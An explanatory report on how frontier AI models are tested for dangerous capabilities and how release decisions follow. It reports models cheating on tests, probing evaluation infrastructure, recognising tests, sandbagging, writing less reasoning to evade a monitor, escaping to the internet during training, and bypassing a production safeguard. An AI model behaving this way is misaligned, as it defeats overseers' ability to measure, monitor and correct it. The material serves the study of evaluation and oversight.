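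**Training a model on the task** can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work where people can supply correct examples, such as known software flaws. But people can't supply examples of a kind of attack they haven't thought of.

Testers can check whether a small token budget is holding a score down by raising the budget. AISI found that scores on its simulated networks were still rising at the largest budgets it tried, so more tokens would have helped. If a score levels off, a tester can be fairly confident that the budget isn't limiting it, though the scaffold still might be, as it was for GPT-4 Turbo.

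**Safety margins.** A developer can act well before a model reaches the dangerous level, but only if warning signs appear early enough for a test to catch them before the model gets there. Barnett and Thiergart point out that one advance could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together. The margin also has to be larger than the measurement error. If a developer had seen GPT-4 Turbo score 5% and set the limit ten times higher, at 50%, the new scaffold would still have taken the model past it.

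None of these replies gives testers a guaranteed upper limit. But Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they argue that failure isn't strong evidence of inability. The strength of that evidence depends on how badly the model fails and how hard the testers tried. If a model can't exploit a simple planted flaw even after training, hints and a large budget, it is very unlikely to be able to break into a hardened browser. Their argument is much more persuasive for a model just below a threshold, where a slightly better method could change the conclusion.

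It is also weaker for misuse than for autonomous action. To assess misuse, testers only have to bring out more of the model's abilities than attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if testers can use a helpful-only version and retrain it while attackers can't. Testers lose that advantage if someone publishes or steals the parameters, and they may never match a well-funded state. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out, so testers would need to do more than outperform human attackers.

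### Cheating can raise a score

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these runs.

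| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks properly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. It scores 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The choice had a much larger effect on Sol's time horizon because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative.

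Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The conclusion was reasonable, but METR reached it without a usable result from its own main test.

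Counting cheating as failure can also understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may be able to do the task properly. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. On the rerun, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

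AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat in AISI's capture-the-flag tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each from 475 runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
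| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. The table counts attempts to cheat, so it doesn't measure how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results. It used an automated monitor to count the attempts and warns that the monitor may have missed some.

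Asking the models whether they had cheated didn't work well as a check. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

A run in which the model cheats can still reveal a danger that testers would miss if they only recorded a failure. In one test, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI's defences held, but the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

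### Recognising a test can change behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the researchers asked the model up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test. They then calculated AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

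The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored higher than its predecessors. The exact figures depend on the method. Questions that work well for one model can work poorly for another, and all the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems.

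They measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. To find out how often a model considers unprompted that it may be in a test, testers look for mentions of this in its reasoning. In OpenAI's system card for Astra, Apollo Research reports such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

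The rate of evaluation awareness depends heavily on the test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra write the next turn in each conversation. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. All these rates may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it states that it is being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic found hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but the effects on its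 behaviour appeared modest.

Other evidence is less reassuring. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of evaluation awareness. The model may therefore be easier to misuse in practice than in tests. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may help the model spot misuse, both in tests and in real conversations.

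Even a modest effect could make a refusal rate misleading. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 80% when it doesn't, and it suspects a test 80% of the time in testing but only 20% of the time in real use. It would refuse 92% of harmful requests in testing and 83% in real use, so the share that gets through would be about twice as high as the tests suggested.

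Developers respond partly by making tests more realistic, which is why OpenAI's coding simulation used real conversations. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the original from a pair of trajectories, that model chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant that it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also repeated its comparison without the tasks in which either model showed signs of evaluation awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol, so awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement.

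Evaluators can also decline to draw a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that wouldn't issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

A model that misbehaves less in tests could be better aligned or better at avoiding detection. In June, METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Astra misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI credits better training and may well be right, but the test results alone can't rule out that Astra is better at hiding its misbehaviour.

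### Sandbagging can lower a score

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, threatens capability tests more directly than evaluation awareness does, because it can make a model seem to need weaker safeguards than it does. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it found that the model could avoid detection. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it tends to.

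A model that tries to game a test may misjudge what the test measures. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game a sandbagging test run by Apollo. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about what the test measured, so its strategy didn't work.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up to find out whether testers could spot sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other team had to identify those two models without knowing the password.

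The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Retraining was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less in a capability test, where the tester wants the model's best score and may not need to know why an earlier score was lower.

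Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but they warn that it may work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers. Training on tasks other than those in the test didn't help, so testers need at least one correct example of the task they are worried about. They also need permission to retrain the model, which many outside evaluators don't have.

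Scores below chance might reveal some sandbagging. A model that knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and will get 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A score that low would suggest that the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory problems. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform didn't show this pattern, so a score at or above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging.

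### Which problem matters for which test

| Problem | Safeguards on | Safeguards off | Misuse or autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Safeguards look stronger if testers miss a good attack | The model looks less capable | Both, but a harder problem for autonomous action |
| Cheating | Little effect on refusal rates | The model looks more capable than it is | Distorts capability estimates for both, and is also evidence of how a model may act on its own |
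| Recognising a test | The model may refuse more often than it would in real use | Mainly a problem if it leads to sandbagging or careless behaviour | Both, but more serious for autonomous action |
| Sandbagging | A smaller concern, because these tests mainly measure refusals | The model looks less capable | Mainly autonomous action |

Test recognition and sandbagging matter more for autonomous action than for misuse because the model itself could decide when to behave differently. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to perform well, and a model that holds back in tests may hold back for that person too.

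Sandbagging could still hide a misuse risk if it came from faulty training. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model to stop refusing might remove only its open refusals, so that it gives deliberately poor answers instead. A helpful-only model with a refusal rate of zero could still score too low, and an attacker who retrained it properly would get better results than the testers did.

### What a reviewer should ask for

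A reviewer should ask how many transcripts people read and how they chose them. A run may succeed because the model cheated, or fail because the model refused, gave up early or had broken tools. If a tester reads 30 randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the true rate could still be almost 10%, so it's better to read every success when there are only a few dozen. The reviewer also needs to know how much of the model's reasoning was visible. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

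Testers should exclude broken tasks from the score. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a model that solves 45 has solved half of the solvable ones. Testers should confirm that a person or a reference program can solve each task, because a task that every model fails may be hard rather than broken. They should exclude the same tasks for every model and publish the scores with and without those tasks.

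Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. Some runs should use different instructions, because METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A tester who tries ten prompts should report all ten results. The best result may be the right one for estimating the model's maximum ability, but it could be highest partly by chance, so the tester should run that prompt again on new tasks.

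Human baselines need almost as much checking as the model's score. OpenAI compares Astra with strong experts on two biology tests. On SecureBio's virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its bar at 31%, the score it estimated would beat 80% of them. Astra scored 56%. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the equivalent bar of 54%. That bar was based on only 19 scientists with PhDs, so it could easily have been several points higher or lower. A reviewer should also ask whether the experts had the same time and tools as the model, and whether they were answering questions in their own speciality.

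Finally, a second organisation should try to reproduce the result. Rerunning the same tasks can catch mistakes in the scaffold or the scoring, while running new ones can show whether the finding holds beyond one test. The reviewer should also check what the outside group was free to publish. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

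## From results to a decision

After testing, a developer has to decide whether to release the model and, increasingly, whether to keep training it. The results with safeguards off determine how the developer can justify a release. If the model clearly can't do the dangerous task, the developer can cite that inability, and how well the model refuses matters much less. If the model can do the task, or might be able to, the developer has to rely on safeguards, security that prevents theft of the parameters, and monitoring that catches misuse the safeguards miss.

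AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. It has published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, and an example of arguing that a system is safe because of its safeguards against misuse.

### Joining the two kinds of evidence

It's tempting to combine capability and safeguards in one score. Emmerson and colleagues let users of their dashboard do this with the formula

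score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where *s* is a safety score based on the model's responses, *c* is its general capability, and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. Higher scores are safer. Suppose a weak model has *s* = 50 and *c* = 10, and a strong one has *s* = 90 and *c* = 50. With equal weights, both score 67. But a developer could defend releasing the weak model by pointing to what it can't do, while the strong model's release would depend on its refusals holding up. The dashboard is useful for comparing models, but a release decision needs a rule that treats these cases differently.

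| Result with safeguards off | What the release can rest on | What could overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | The model's inability | A better scaffold, a bigger budget or further training |
| Too close to call | Safeguards, as if the model had crossed the threshold | A new jailbreak, or better tests that show the precaution was unnecessary |
| Above the threshold | Safeguards, security and monitoring | A universal jailbreak, stolen parameters, or misbehaviour that the monitors miss |

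Developers don't run every resource-intensive test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a sequence of tests in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The developer first compares the new model on relevant benchmarks with a model already judged safe without safeguards. If the new model does consistently worse, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, it tests whether the model removes a bottleneck, an obstacle that experts think would stop an attacker. If no bottleneck remains, it simulates a large part of the attack, for example in a trial with novices. In practice, developers may run these tests in parallel or go back and forth between them.

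A developer can also argue that a new model is safe because it is about as capable as an older one and will have the same safeguards that made the older one safe. This is a weaker argument, because they may not work as well on the new model. For example, OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, so a monitor that reads that reasoning may catch less.

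When a model crosses a threshold, some companies' frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards, while others require a second assessment with the safeguards in place. METR (2025) outlines a process in which the developer compares the assessed risk with predefined tiers, checks how well its mitigations work, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. Outside assessment "may inform" the decision, but the developer makes it. Of the twelve company policies that METR reviewed in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

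### Safety margins

A safety margin has to cover two things: how much better the model might do with better elicitation, and how much the developer's models will improve before the next test. If both are multiples of the measured ability, the rule is

measured ability × elicitation factor × growth before the next test < threshold

Suppose the threshold is a 40-hour task, better tools could double the length of task the model can handle, and ability doubles every four months. These numbers are invented, although AISI finds that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. If the next test is six months away, ability will grow by a factor of about 2.8 before then, or about 5.7 with better tools. The model would therefore have to measure below about seven hours now to be safely under the threshold. Testing every two months would raise that limit to about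 14 hours, so more frequent testing lets a developer work with a smaller margin.

The growth factor applies to a model still in training, or to its successors. A released model's parameters may stay the same, but its users can find better tools. The margin should also be larger for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of deployment and planned increases in model size among the considerations that affect when to test.

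Developers can look for early signs of a jump during training. One possible sign is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI wants developers to share. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a logarithmic version of the measure, where lower is better. He associated values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more such abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7.

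A forecast like that could help a developer decide when to schedule its next full evaluation, but it would be a poor substitute for one. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could cross a dangerous threshold while its perplexity stayed the same.

### When to test again

A capability result goes out of date when the test conditions change. The Frontier Model Forum advises that new abilities such as computer use or extended reasoning may need their own assessment, even in a model that does worse on ordinary benchmarks. A new scaffold also warrants its own assessment, because it can let the same model complete a task it previously failed.

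Price cuts are easier to overlook. If the price per token falls by 60%, the same money buys 2.5 times as many tokens, or about 1.3 doublings of the token budget. On cyber tasks where each doubling raises the score, an attacker gets that improvement without spending more. A tester who recorded how the score rose with the token budget can estimate the effect without rerunning the tests, unless the new budget is well above those tested.

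New products raise the same question. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the model. An always-on agent has more time to pursue a goal, and more chances to go wrong, than a model answering questions in a chat. OpenAI was right to update the card, but the value of the update depends on the new tests behind it.

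Arguments about marginal risk also go out of date. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A developer could cite the narrower gap to argue that its own model now adds less risk, but it could equally mean that the world has become more dangerous and that defenders need help sooner.

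### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Its framework requires safeguards for Critical capabilities during development as well as before release, so OpenAI acted without waiting for certainty. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened protection of the parameters, and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including training and evaluation. Constantin reports that the monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

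A "too close to call" result should lead to tighter controls before there is proof, as it did here. Waiting for proof would have left a possibly Critical model running under weaker controls for more than three weeks, until the designation on 1 September. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the mistake would have caused some delay and wasted some computing power.

The system card, published with the release on 3 September, gives important details that the announcement left out. OpenAI told the experts supervising the browser and operating-system tests to intervene only for safety and validation, and forbade them to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In the operating-system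 test, Astra gained full control within 12 hours. Given the limits on the experts, these results are good evidence that Astra met the "without human intervention" part of the threshold.

Irregular's results point the other way on another part of OpenAI's threshold, which requires exploits in "many hardened" systems. In Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The rating therefore depends on how much protection a system needs to count as hardened. Since there were already working attacks on a current browser and operating system, it was sensible to err toward a rating of Critical.

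### Was Astra safe enough to release?

To release the model after the rating, OpenAI still had to show that its safeguards would stop both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It first gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

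The evidence that the safeguards would hold up against malicious users was fairly strong. Refusals had improved, and OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, even though they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them, though a longer search might well find more jailbreaks.

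The evidence on the model's own behaviour was weaker. According to Socket, Astra received 34 serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation of coding work, less than half as many as Sol. At that rate, about one in 1,600, a million similar tasks would produce more than 600 flags. Not all of them would be harmful, but one of the 34 involved bypassing a production safeguard, and another involved using a service credential to read Slack messages.

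OpenAI needs monitoring to catch such cases, and Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target and said that a monitor would read only its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack. The monitor in OpenAI's products sees both reasoning and actions, but it runs alongside the agent and may not intervene until after a harmful action. For some kinds of programming access, it can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

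The outside evidence published later supported the capability rating more than the case for release. In AISI's Zero Energy runs, Astra took over a defended simulated network. But in AISI's September simulation, it completed attacks outside the permitted scope more often than OpenAI's older models did, although OpenAI's own tests had found it better at staying in scope. The release therefore depends more on monitoring and on the cyber classifiers, which AISI had switched off, and less on the model's good behaviour.

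### A less certain decision about biology

OpenAI also rated Astra High for biology but not Critical, and the evidence for both conclusions is much less direct. OpenAI reports that Astra passed the indicative score for High on three of four tests. Two of those three may be saturated. The company gave the High rating as a precaution and says that laboratory trials could change its mind.

OpenAI tested for Critical capabilities, which involve experts developing new threats, with four prediction tasks based on laboratory data. These tasks are safe stand-ins for biological design.

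| What the model had to predict | Provisional threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package genetic material | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI concluded from these four failures that Astra wasn't Critical. The failures support that conclusion only if the tests are easier than designing a dangerous pathogen and any model that could design one would also pass them. OpenAI says the first condition holds for the protein task, which is more constrained than open-ended design. But it also describes the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra reached 88% of the threshold on the virus-shell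 task, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed that result.

One test that OpenAI is retiring shows how unreliable such evidence can be. Astra scored 0% on a task about protein binding, although the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI had meant to hide how many of the five options in each question were correct, but some earlier checkpoints of the model inferred the number from a variable name in the test software. A developer that relied on this test alone could have been reassured by a score that was a poor measure of the model's ability in biology.

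The High safeguards make a mistake here less harmful because they already block much of the relevant help. They wouldn't necessarily be enough for a Critical model, which under OpenAI's framework also needs protection during development.

### Stopping a model before release

In autumn 2026, OpenAI began making more of its safety decisions during training. On 20 September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This incident is better evidence that the monitoring works than OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors, because in September the company didn't know in advance what it was looking for.

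OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now asks for safety cases throughout training, keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet, and has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI accepts that these measures slow releases. Under them, a dangerous-capability result can stop a training run, where previously it might only have delayed a launch.

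### What the law requires

A law can require testing, reporting or auditing without requiring the other two. Testing means running evaluations, reporting means telling a regulator or the public about them, and auditing means having an outsider check whether the developer did what it claimed.

Emmerson and colleagues explain that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. Article 55 doesn't specify which technical evaluations provide meaningful evidence. A developer could therefore describe both a saturated question set and a laboratory trial as model evaluation, though only the trial would reveal much about a novice's chances of success.

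Developers that voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance must define its risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities and risk estimates, according to the text reproduced by METR. Signatories are also expected to use independent outside evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. This outside testing is narrower than an audit of the whole decision.

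California's law mainly requires reporting. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a commitment in it can be a breach of the law. However, a developer could comply fully with a framework that sets weak thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any.

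### Should developers judge their own models?

In Astra's case, OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, built the safeguards and decided they were good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership made the decision. Both relied on an internal Safeguards Report, but OpenAI has published only a summary of it. An outsider can check some of the capability evidence but can't fully reconstruct why the company considered the remaining risk acceptable.

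In its defence, OpenAI lost time and money by reaching this conclusion. It had begun rewriting its framework in August, when a looser cyber threshold would have been convenient, yet it judged Astra on 1 September against the wording it had quoted on 7 August. This is some evidence of good faith, although a Critical rating is also publicity for a model's power. It gives less reassurance about how the company would act if it had more to lose.

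Some of the secrecy is justified. The full report contains details that could help attackers, and OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into because their makers might not have fixed the flaws. But a company can keep such details from the public and still show them to an independent reviewer, so the need for secrecy is a poor argument against an outside audit. OpenAI already did something similar when it shared its confidential biological attack scenarios with selected outsiders for feedback.

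The case for discretion is strongest when a test result is misleading. Under a rigid rule, OpenAI would have taken Astra's 0% on protein binding at face value. Instead, its staff read the transcripts and found the fault. A developer can keep that freedom and still commit in advance to explaining any departure from its planned tests, so that outsiders can see whether its judgement always favours release.

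Competition is harder to deal with, because a company that delays a model alone may lose customers to a less careful one. To address this, OpenAI proposed common thresholds in November, each with its own safety check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, given how much Astra's release depends on it. But until developers agree on a pass mark, each will still decide for itself whether its monitoring is good enough.
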